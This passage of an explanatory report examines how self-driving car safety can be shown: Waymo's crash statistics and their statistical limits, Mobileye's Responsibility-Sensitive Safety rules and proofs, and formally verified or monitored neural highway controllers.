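A very large improvement would be much easier to demonstrate than the 20% in Kalra and Paddock's example. If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes were 80% below a human rate of 1.10, it would have about an 87% chance of showing some improvement after 570 million miles. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would reach that mileage in about a year and a half. Until then, the case that Waymo reduces deaths has to rely on its low number of serious injuries and on simulations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in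 Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Unlike a count of real deaths, these results depend on the simulator having reproduced the crashes correctly.

### When the software changes

A risk bound calculated from past miles applies only to the cars and software that drove them. Waymo changes its software often. The August 2025 release introduced the school bus fault, so the millions of miles driven before it could not have revealed the problem.

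The strictest response is to restart the count with each release. Waymo drives almost enough miles to do this for injury crashes. Over the 50.7 million miles it drove in one recent quarter, average human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes, and Waymo would have about 34 at its usual rate. If a release doubled Waymo's rate, the increase would be obvious within three months.

One quarter of driving would not be enough to judge rarer outcomes. Waymo usually has about one injury crash with a pedestrian per quarter, so a release that doubled that rate could easily go unnoticed. A quarter without any deaths would give an upper limit of about 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate. No release is likely to stay on the road long enough for its own miles to give a tight limit on its death rate.

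Waymo therefore pools the miles of all its releases. It argues that vehicle safety research often groups several manufacturers' versions of a technology, and that recent miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown. More than a third of the miles date from 2026. The results have also been stable. An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, compared with 82% now, although the mix of cities has changed.

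Waymo's figures to the end of March already implied three serious crashes, so the newest quarter added none. The zero-event bound for that quarter is 0.06 per million miles, less than a third of the human benchmark of 0.21. This assumes that no recent crash is still waiting for its police report.

Evidence from an old release can carry over to a new one if engineers can establish that the new version is at most k times as dangerous as the old one. If the old version drove n miles without an event, its rate is at most 3/n, so the new version's rate is at most 3k/n. The old miles then count as n/k miles driven by the new version. With k = 2, 271 million old miles count as about 136 million new ones.

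But k has to come from simulation, track tests or an analysis of what the engineers changed, because it can't come from the old miles. All three rely on a model of the situations the car will meet.

### New cities

Moving to a new city has the same effect as changing the software, except that the roads change instead of the car. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) made no comparison for Atlanta because its cars had driven too few miles there. By June 2026, they had driven 8.6 million miles there with no serious crashes, which Waymo reports as a 100% reduction.

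Atlanta's record of zero serious crashes is weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers. Average human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over the same distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about 15% of the time. The upper limit on the fleet's rate is 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. Atlanta's record on injuries of any kind is already convincing, with about 7 crashes compared with 56 expected at the human benchmark rate.

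Early results can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. IIHS found that Waymos in Austin crashed 4% more often than human drivers, but it based this on the small number of miles they had driven there by the end of 2024. Waymo's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes in the city.

Waymo's fleet now operates in 15 US cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, but its crash comparison covers five metropolitan areas. None of the five gets much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo still has few miles. Low crash rates in those areas are a good reason to expect low rates in a new city, but that assumes the new city resembles them in whatever affects the software's driving.

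### One badly handled situation

Suppose Waymo's software has a fault like Car B's. Some situation comes up once in 100 million miles, and the car seriously injures someone every time. Over 271 million miles we would expect this to happen about 2.7 times, so it could account for all three serious crashes. Waymo's reduction would still be 95%. At the current mileage the fault would injure about two people a year, and more as the fleet grew.

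Breaking the record down by crash type helps only with the categories researchers thought to use. The pedestrian category, for instance, doesn't separate children from adults or people standing from people lying in the road. Dividing the categories further leaves fewer events in each group, which widens the intervals.

Some dangerous behaviour never enters the record because it doesn't cause a crash, as when a car drives past a school bus and misses the children. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when another driver swerves to avoid it and hits a tree. The comparison excludes these crashes because police data on human drivers do too, which is fair but still omits some harm.

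The assumption that events are independent is also weaker because the cars share software. One fault can cause several incidents, as with the seven construction-zone incidents in a single day. If crashes cluster like this, the true intervals are wider than the ones calculated here.

### The case for counting crashes

Still, crash counts measure harm to real people on real roads, which no test or proof can do. Nobody has to write down in advance what the car must avoid, or model how pedestrians move or how well brakes grip in the rain. If a sensor fails, a remote worker gives a wrong answer or a cautious stop causes a crash behind the car, any resulting injuries are counted, even if no engineer anticipated the cause.

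Waymo's figures imply that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had. Smart Cities Dive quotes the head of the US association of state highway safety offices, who argues that such data should count for more than a single viral video. That seems right as a reply to someone who wants to ban the cars over one crash, but it's a weaker reply to someone who has found a repeatable fault, since the fault needs fixing whatever the average crash rate is.

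Another objection from critics, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), is that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars, so the result mostly reflects automatic emergency braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models with modern driver assistance. Waymo's newer cars therefore explain very little of the gap.

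Another objection is that average human driving, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, is too low a standard. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are, and that no one knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it doesn't establish how safe the cars ought to be. Waymo says its crash data aren't meant to settle what is safe enough. It decides that before each release through a separate safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe.

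Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that such overall figures can serve as publicity that plays down rare cases and minor incidents. The best protection is to let outsiders calculate the figures themselves, but for most companies they can't, because US rules require operators to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for either without their mileage.

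## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a proof that rests on assumptions

Waymo's 271 million miles of driving are too few to estimate precisely how often its cars kill people. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argued that mileage was the wrong kind of evidence. They wanted at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. Showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, all driven with the same planning software.

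Three researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), with a proof that a car obeying them never causes a crash. The proof covers the car's behavior regardless of how its software makes decisions, so it still applies after a software update as long as the new version obeys the rules.

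### Five rules

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way. A green light doesn't entitle a car to hit another one that is stuck in the junction.
4. Take care where you can't see much.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing a different one.

RSS turns the first two rules into minimum safe distances, one along the lane and one across it. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are closer than both minimums. Two cars side by side on a motorway are too close lengthwise, but they aren't in danger because they are far enough apart sideways. A car following another in the same lane is too close sideways, so it has to stay far enough behind.

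When a situation becomes dangerous, each car must make a "proper response", which depends on which of the two distances became too short last. A car that has come too close from behind must brake. If two cars side by side drift towards each other, both must stop moving sideways. So if a driver cuts in too closely and keeps moving sideways, that driver breaks the rules, not the driver behind.

The fifth rule applies when someone else fails to respond properly. The car must then take an evasive manoeuvre if it can find one that would work assuming the other driver carries on as before, but there is no proof that such a manoeuvre exists. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page, the car should cross a lane line or use the shoulder if it has to.

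### The following distance

To derive the distance for the first rule, suppose that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The calculation uses six quantities:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will apply afterwards.
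- b_max is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car.

In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating while it responds. It covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a. Stopping from that speed takes another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min). The front car meanwhile travels v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops, which gives the rear car that much extra room. The minimum gap is therefore

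d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if this is negative.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so we also have to rule out a collision before then. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that b_min is smaller than b_max. If the front car is faster at first, the gap grows. Once the speeds are equal, the front car slows more quickly, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the beginning or at the end.

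Take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.75 m while responding and reaches 26 m/s. If b_min is 4 m/s², it needs another 84.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 39.1 m, so the minimum gap is 58 m. If b_min is 6 m/s², the rear car needs 56.3 m to stop after responding, and the gap falls to 30 m.

### Why the car never hits the one ahead

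The proof is an induction over time. The rear car starts from a standstill, and the rules forbid it to set off while the gap is too short. If the gap later becomes too short, it was still long enough immediately before, so by the derivation above the car can respond, brake and stop without a collision. It keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and if it has stopped, it waits. Either way it ends up in a safe situation, where the same argument applies again, so no collision can occur at any stage.

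The argument also works when there are many cars. Each car ahead only limits how much the rear car may accelerate, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies all the others. The argument would fail if the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because the car might then have to accelerate and brake at once.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the induction to several lanes, junctions and blocked views. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a version of the proof for the lengthwise direction, checked with a theorem prover.

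The step of the proof that deals with blocked views looks incomplete. It considers two road users who can't see each other because a third is in the way, but not two separated by a building or fence, which is the paper's first example of a blocked view. The paper's speed limits for hidden road users are presumably meant to cover that case, but the proof doesn't work through it.

### The price of each number

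The table gives the gap at 25 m/s for several choices of braking, with the response time and acceleration unchanged:

| Rear car's braking, b_min | Front car's hardest braking, b_max | Minimum gap | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 m | 2.3 s |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m | 1.2 s |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 38 m | 1.5 s |
| 6 m/s² | no limit | 69 m | 2.8 s |

The proof is valid for every row, but some rows offer less protection than others. Suppose the car keeps the 30 m gap, but worn tyres limit its braking to 4 m/s² instead of 6. In the worst case, it hits the stopped car ahead at 54 km/h. If it can brake at 6 m/s² but the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it hits at 35 km/h.

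Response time matters just as much for learned policies. Qwen-Drive-1.0, the vision-language-action model discussed earlier, took about 1.2 seconds to compute a plan in one test. With a response time of ρ = 1.2 s, the 30 m gap becomes 55 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. If a car allows for unlimited braking by the car in front, as in the last row, it has to treat that car as if it were standing still, and they say normal traffic couldn't flow that way. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, with different ones for wet roads, snow and ice.

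*SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting how road users will move, instead infers their braking and acceleration limits from their recent movements. These limits are more realistic on average, but they are a poor basis for a guarantee, because a driver who has braked gently so far can still brake hard when a child runs into the road.

### Causing a crash and being in one

RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that the only way to rule this out is to stay in the parking lot. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has others ahead, behind and on both sides, and it may be unable to avoid a crash if one of them swerves into it.

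Responsibility-Sensitive Safety holds a road user responsible for a crash if they did not give the proper response beforehand. A car that obeys the rules is therefore never responsible, by definition. Two other results do not follow from the definition alone. First, a car that responds properly won't hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse. Second, if everyone obeys the rules, nobody crashes, so in every crash at least one road user broke them.

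The second result offers limited assurance on roads where most drivers don't know about RSS. *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* (Qi, 2024) concludes that RSS alone can't guarantee safety among human drivers, and proposes a strategy that tolerates their errors.

The person who broke the rules may also not be the one who gets hurt. Suppose our car follows another at 25 m/s with the 30 m gap, and a broken-down car is hidden from view in the lane ahead. The car in front swerves around it at the last moment. Our car now has about 35 m to stop but needs 69 m. If it can't swerve either, it hits the broken-down car at roughly 70 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss this scenario and conclude that the following car is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance. They are unsure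 whether the driver who swerved can be blamed, since that car wasn't in the collision.

They reject the remedy of keeping enough distance to stop for a hidden stationary car. At 30 m/s with braking of 10 m/s², that would take at least 45 m, or 1.5 seconds, and people on motorways often drive much closer. But their formula requires 2.3 seconds in the first row of the table, so whether RSS fits normal traffic also depends on the values used in the formula.

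*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises a different objection to the definition. Under RSS, a driver who departs from the proper response in a way that helps others is still responsible if a crash follows. The paper instead measures how much each road user's movement reduces the others' options. This measure is closer to the everyday notion of cause, but it doesn't come with a proof that crashes won't happen.

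### What the paper assumes about pedestrians

The treatment of pedestrians is short, about a page, and uses three examples.

In the first, a person stands on a residential street, where pedestrians have priority. The paper allows for the person to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brake at 2 m/s². The person moves 25 cm in each phase, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of 50 cm radius around the starting point. This assumes that the pedestrian will notice the danger and stop. Someone who steps out while looking at a phone and keeps walking at 1.5 m/s will have moved 3 m after two seconds.

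The second person stands on the pavement at a crossing with a red light. The car may pass at normal speed, "without worrying about the pedestrian". If the person steps out when the car is far enough away, it must brake. If they step out too late for the car to brake in time and it hits them, the car is not responsible.

The third person runs along a residential street at 10 km/h. The paper gives the necessary distance as roughly 15 m and says it uses the same values as in the first example. Those values give 2.7·0.5 + ½·2·0.5² + 3.7²/(2·2), or about 5 m. The printed figure is more cautious, so the error would not make a car more dangerous, but it suggests that nobody had worked through this part as carefully as the rules for cars.

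RSS covers a child hidden behind a parked car in one sentence, which lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't run into its path. Luo and colleagues built almost exactly this scene to test driving models. A car could obey RSS there, pass the parked vehicle without slowing down, brake as soon as it saw the pedestrian and still hit them. RSS lets regulators raise the speed that cars must assume for hidden pedestrians on particular streets, which would force the car to slow down. Without such a setting, ReCogDrive's learned tendency to slow before parked vehicles protects the pedestrian better than the RSS proof does.

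IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), slides from a group writing a standard on such assumptions, presents the same choice. Its example is whether a driver would expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at any moment. Most drivers wouldn't, and they're usually right.

### Is this provable safety?

In 2024 David Manheim, who works on AI risk, used RSS to argue that proofs can be useful in the physical world. His plan combines three kinds of evidence. The car's basic software would run on a kernel (the core of an operating system) proven free of certain programming errors. RSS would establish that the driving decisions don't cause crashes. Engineers would then measure how often the sensors fail and include that rate in the overall claim. If a neural network does the driving, a simpler program could keep it within the rules (discussed in a later section).

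A critic replied that RSS was far from a formal account of how to avoid accidents, because the road may be more slippery than the car estimates, the software may misread the lane layout even if every sensor works, and an obstruction may force the car off the marked road. The critic first said that RSS didn't mention pedestrians, then accepted that the paper does, but only very briefly and on the assumption that they follow the rules too. In the critic's view, RSS proves something about a simplified world, and the hard part of any safety claim is showing that it holds on a real street.

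Manheim's original wording was easy to criticize. It said that cars following RSS would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong. He changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions, including pedestrians who jump out where the car can't avoid them. But he kept the narrower claim, arguing that slippery roads and weak brakes are ordinary engineering problems with measurable failure rates. Nobody expects a careful human driver to avoid every person who leaps out from behind an obstacle, and a standard that allowed no harm would require a machine that controlled everyone else.

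The paper supports him on some points. It allows different braking values for wet and icy roads, and it has rules for places without lanes, such as parking lots. Correcting "have" to "cause" also weakens the claim less than it might seem, because no driver on a shared road can promise more than not to cause an accident.

The critic still has the stronger argument about misread scenes, because RSS takes the positions of other road users, the lanes and the priorities as given. A car that mistakes a side road for a priority road can follow every rule and drive into crossing traffic. Similarly, Waymo's car in Austin passed a school bus after a remote worker told it that the bus had no active signals. Manheim's claim also depends on a more settled meaning of "cause" than the word has. Many people would say that a car caused a child's death if it passed parked cars too fast, whatever its rules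 allowed it to assume.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, questioned whether sensor failure rates can fill the gap. A controller can drive cautiously only if the perception system reports how uncertain its output is. Dietterich considers this a solved problem for conditions like those in the training data. In unfamiliar conditions, the system must first detect that something is new, which it can do only if it represents new things differently from known ones. He believes nobody can guarantee this. Prediction has the same problem, since a car will encounter toddlers, kangaroos and kinds of scooter that came out after it was trained. He concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved.

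His objection also applies to how Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing. They rely on at least two independent subsystems to detect each object, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to check them. Suppose each subsystem misses something dangerous in one hour out of 32,000. If the misses are independent, both subsystems fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if neither has been trained on a person lying in the road, both may miss that person every time, as Car B does, and tests on ordinary recordings won't reveal the shared failure.

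Manheim agreed with Dietterich about open worlds in general but didn't think the point defeated his own narrower aim. He drew a comparison with secure software, where a proof that a program has no memory errors is worth having even though it doesn't stop anyone from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

Dietterich then suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", stating every assumption, and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce them. Manheim liked this and renamed his post. The proof stays the same under the new name, but a buyer or regulator can now see that they need to check the assumptions.

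Weakening an assumption can force a car to drive more slowly. If a car may no longer assume that hidden children stay put, it may have to stop for a child who appears 10 m ahead. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, braking of 6 m/s² and no acceleration while it responds, it can stop in time only at about 30 km/h or less. If the child could appear 5 m ahead, the limit is about 19 km/h. These limits seem reasonable past a few parked cars near a school, but most passengers would find them very slow if they applied on every street with parked cars.

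Dietterich also pointed out that a proof at release doesn't keep a system safe afterwards. Somebody has to watch for near misses, find their causes and update the design. A company that cuts the staff who do this can make its cars more dangerous even though the proof hasn't changed.

### Who sets the assumptions now

Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* reports that Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, brought RSS to IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, as a starting point for an industry standard. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, appeared in April 2022. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* reports that about 30 members adopted it and that the group presented it to NHTSA, to the UN's Economic Commission for Europe and to officials in China.

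The standard lists the minimum assumptions that developers must consider about the foreseeable behaviour of other road users. It is technology-neutral, so a company can comply without using RSS. According to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction and "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios". Dietterich considered perception and prediction the two hardest problems.

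IEEE 3321, a companion document from 2025, describes how developers can find and check values for the assumptions, which suggests that developers still largely choose those values themselves. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment to the main standard that adds scenarios and kinds of road user. It lists eight active voting companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but not Mobileye.

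Researchers also use RSS to evaluate driving systems. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to cars that offload some of their computing to outside machines. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses it to generate difficult test scenes for driving models, but replaces the RSS distances with ones based on what a car can physically do. The RSS distances were too cautious for this purpose, because many scenes that count as dangerous under RSS still leave a car plenty of room to escape. *ScenePilot* looks for scenes that a car could survive but the tested policy doesn't.

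### The cost in traffic

Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 m long and drives at 25 m/s, a lane carries about 1,420 cars an hour with 58 m gaps and about 2,570 with 30 m gaps. The longer gap corresponds to a b_min of 4 m/s² and the shorter to 6 m/s², so a regulator who chose b_min would also be choosing the road's capacity.

Mobileye has argued that safety needn't reduce road capacity. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes a roadmap for using the same kind of mathematics in ordinary human-driven cars, so that they brake early and gently before an emergency develops while keeping the normal flow of traffic.

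The best direct test of RSS is *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which took 6,146 car-following episodes from recorded freeway driving in Shanghai, 223 of them near crashes, and simulated automated cars in place of the human drivers. RSS made at least 80% of the near crashes less severe, but it tended to be overly conservative. The researchers then replaced the assumed maximum acceleration with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, and added a small gap for when the cars are standing still. Cars with the modified rule drove faster on average and kept smaller gaps.

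In the example above, a car at steady speed would use a = 0, which cuts the 30 m gap to 25.5 m before the standstill gap is added. An automated car controls its own accelerator, so it could ensure this assumption holds by not speeding up while it responds. This is a much safer way to shorten the gap than assuming that the driver ahead will brake gently.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly measured how much RSS reduces traffic flow on real roads. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies RSS's rule for following distance to air taxis, notes that RSS formally assures safety but not traffic flow. *Optimization of Adaptive Cruise Control Strategies Based on the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety Model* (2025) tests RSS only in simulation, with a lead car that changes speed abruptly.

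The nearest evidence from real roads comes from *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025). In its tests, both human drivers and assistance systems changed lanes into gaps shorter than a UN regulation requires. Drivers behind often tolerated a short gap and let it grow slowly, so they didn't have to brake hard. The tests didn't involve RSS, but they suggest that in dense traffic, a car with strict distance rules would have to wait for gaps that other drivers don't leave, or rely on smaller safety margins.

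## A neural highway controller with a proof of no collisions

The RSS proof covers any car that obeys the rules, but it can't show that a particular neural network obeys them. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), Prebet, Teuber and Platzer tried to show this for small networks that drive on a simulated highway. They first proved that a car never hits the one ahead, however long it drives, if its controller chooses only certain accelerations. Then they checked whether two trained networks kept to those accelerations. Neither did, although each had completed 1,000 simulated drives without a crash.

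### The task

The task comes from the 2025 case study of ABZ, a conference on rigorous software methods. A car drives along a straight, single-lane highway in a simulator called highway-env, with other cars ahead or behind. Once a second, the network receives five numbers for each of up to five cars, including the one it controls. The numbers give the car's position and speed along and across the road, and whether the car is present.

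The network learns to drive by reinforcement learning. It outputs three scores, for braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest score. The simulator supplies the positions and speeds directly, so the car has no cameras.

### A model of choices and motion

Prebet and colleagues describe the cars in differential dynamic logic, a mathematical language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. One round of their model has four steps:

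1. The other car chooses any acceleration between its hardest braking and its strongest acceleration.
2. Our car's controller chooses an acceleration. It can skip this step if it last made a choice less than T seconds ago.
3. A car that has come to a stop or reached the speed limit gets an acceleration of zero if it would otherwise reverse or speed.
4. Both cars move for some length of time, with position changing at the rate of the speed and speed changing at the rate of the acceleration.

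The model repeats this round any number of times. In the logic, [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α. Here, α is the repeated round and φ is the statement that the cars haven't collided. Because the motion in step 4 can end at any moment, [α]φ means that the cars don't collide at any moment of the trip.

### Which accelerations are allowed

The condition is the RSS following distance with T as the response time and the controller's chosen acceleration, a, in place of the highest possible one. Our car drives at speed v and can always brake at b or harder. The car ahead drives at v_f, never brakes harder than B, and is a gap g away. If our car would still be moving after T seconds, it may choose a only if

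v·T + ½·a·T² + (v + a·T)²/(2b) < g + v_f²/(2B).

If the controller chooses to brake at b or harder, the condition is simply v²/(2b) < g + v_f²/(2B).

The case study uses T = 1 s and B = 5 m/s², and one version of it uses b = 3 m/s². If both cars drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the condition allows the following:

| Gap | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| Over 115 m | Accelerate at 5 m/s², hold speed or brake |
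| 67 to 115 m | Hold speed or brake |
| 42 to 67 m | Brake |
| Under 42 m | None with a guarantee |

### The invariant

An invariant is a property that every permitted step preserves. Here, the invariant is that the cars aren't touching and that, if both braked now, ours at rate b and the other at rate B, ours would stop without hitting the other. The full version also allows for the time left until the next decision. The proof assumes that the invariant is true at the start and shows that each round keeps it true.

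Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s with a gap of 70 m. Our car may hold its speed, because the gap is over 67 m. At that moment, the car ahead starts to brake at 5 m/s². One second later it has slowed to 20 m/s, and the gap is 67.5 m. Our car now needs 104.2 m to stop and the car ahead needs 40 m, so the invariant requires a gap of more than 64.2 m. The actual gap is 3.3 m larger than that, so the invariant still holds.

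Holding speed for another second would require a gap of 89 m, so our car has to brake. If both cars brake to a stop, they end up 3.3 m apart.

The researchers wrote the proof in KeYmaera X, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. The proof for one car following another has about 21,000 steps. Its constants are symbols rather than fixed numbers, so a regulator who changed b from 3 to 4 m/s² wouldn't need a new proof.

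A second theorem covers a car with another behind it. In the worst case, the car behind accelerates as hard as it can, so our car's fallback is to accelerate too. Each theorem involves only two cars, and they can't simply be combined, because a car between two others might need to brake for the one ahead and accelerate for the one behind at the same time. RSS avoids this conflict by never requiring a car to speed up for one behind it.

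### Why the length of the trip doesn't matter

A simulation follows one sequence of choices by the other driver from one starting position, and there are infinitely many of both. Some verification tools calculate the set of all states the cars could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. They can't calculate these sets exactly, so they overestimate them slightly to avoid missing any reachable state. In *Vancomycert*, a study of a neural network that doses an antibiotic, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) point out that these overestimates compound from step to step. Eventually the calculated set can include collisions that could never happen, and the proof fails.

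Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, note that the guarantees from such tools usually last seconds, not minutes or hours. An hour's drive with one decision per second has 3,600 steps.

Each round that starts in a state satisfying the invariant also ends in one, so the proof covers any number of rounds, and there is no need to calculate where the cars will be after 3,600 steps. The induction behind RSS works the same way.

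Sirman and colleagues use the same idea for their antibiotic. Their invariant is that the drug's concentration in the blood stays within the safe limit. The network preserves this invariant if the current concentration plus the peak from the next dose never exceeds that limit.

### Connecting the proof to a network

The theorem applies to a controller that makes only allowed choices, so the researchers still have to show that the network makes them. A method called ModelPlex derives a formula from the model that takes the network's inputs and outputs and determines whether the action is allowed. Prebet and colleagues use this formula in three ways:

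- A monitor checks the network's action while the car drives and replaces it with braking if it isn't allowed.
- A shield picks the action with the highest score among those allowed. If the network wants to accelerate but may only hold its speed or brake, the shield can let it hold its speed.
- VerSAILLE, the method that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer introduced in 2024, checks the network before it drives. It turns the proved condition into a question about the network alone: is there any input that satisfies the invariant for which the network picks an action that isn't allowed? If there is none, the theorem applies to the network without a monitor.

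VerSAILLE can ignore inputs that violate the invariant, because a car that starts within the invariant and makes only allowed choices never reaches them.

The search for a bad input relies on the network being built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and is linear within each one. Standard verification tools use this property, but they accept only linear conditions, and the condition on acceleration contains squared speeds.

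The team's tool, NCubeV, encloses these curves between straight lines, runs a standard verifier, and then checks each apparent violation against the exact formula. Given enough time, it either proves the network safe or finds every region with a violation. In the worst case, each additional ReLU doubles the work. The largest networks Teuber and colleagues had verified by 2024 had 270 ReLUs.

They had some success with networks of that size, which advise pilots on avoiding another aircraft. They checked eight cases, each with a different previous instruction to the pilot, and assumed the other aircraft was flying level. In two cases, they proved in under half an hour that the network's instructions to climb or descend were safe. They found faults in the other six. In one example, the network replaced an instruction to climb with one to descend, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds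 later.

### What the highway networks did

Prebet and colleagues couldn't apply the proof to the networks supplied with the case study, because the actions had different effects in the simulator than in the written specification. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car, but in the simulator it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore speed up after braking, because its new target would be 15 m/s. They corrected the setting and trained a new network with two layers of 256 ReLUs.

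They tested it 1,000 times in ordinary simulated traffic and 1,000 times behind a car that made an emergency stop. In the emergency test, the controlled car could brake only at the minimum rate. Every test began in a state that satisfied the invariant, so a safe controller could have avoided every crash.

| Car ahead | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0% crashed, reward 17.6 | 0%, 16.7 | 0%, 17.6 |
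| Emergency stop | 99.6% crashed, reward 5.4 | 0%, 16.5 | 0%, 16.5 |

NCubeV then searched the network for violations with one car ahead. In 3.6 hours, it found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network chose an action that wasn't allowed. Simulations based on examples from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, whereas the 1,000 random tests had produced none. Braking would have prevented all 538. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, the simulations produced 3,593 crashes.

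The network probably never learned to brake in time because the other cars in the simulator rarely brake hard. They follow a formula designed for studying traffic jams. Like Car B, the network failed in a situation that hardly ever came up in training.

The researchers changed the training for the second network. In each round, a car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80% of the starting states satisfied the invariant. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 ReLUs to make it easier to verify, and assumed that the car could always brake at the full 5 m/s². This network did not crash in 1,000 tests behind a braking car, which would normally put its crash rate in such tests below 0.3% at 95% confidence.

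It also failed verification. With up to four cars ahead, NCubeV took 1.9 hours to find 11,059 regions with violations. Simulations based on these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

The test and verification results are compatible. The researchers suspect that the simulator starts its tests from only a small part of the allowed states, while the verifier searches all of them. The verifier shows that the network can fail, but the number of regions isn't a failure rate, because some may be tiny or correspond to situations that almost never occur on a road. The developer needs other evidence to know how often the network will fail.

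The study therefore contains a proof of no collisions for the rule and for a network whose actions are checked against it, but not for either network driving alone.

### How often the network was overruled

Prebet and colleagues don't report how often the monitor or the shield intervened, but the rewards give some indication of how each affected performance. In ordinary traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5%, while the shield left it unchanged. The shield held the car's speed in 6.3% of time steps, while the monitored network never did.

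In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues tested the networks originally supplied with the case study alongside a program that orders the car to slow down whenever the gap is shorter than the RSS distance. On a single lane, with one decision a second, the program overrode the ordinary network 21% of the time. It overrode a second network, which the case study's designers had rewarded for causing collisions, 51% of the time. The second network crashed in all 50 runs without the program and in none with it.

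The ordinary network hadn't crashed in any of its 50 runs even without the program, so a high rate of interventions can mean that the rule is cautious rather than that the network is dangerous.

A stricter version of the program, which always assumed the worst possible speeds, intervened less often with the ordinary network, at 15%. But the car covered only 80 m in 100 seconds, compared with 970 m without the program. The car slowed down until no other car was in view, which switched the program off, and the network then stopped it.

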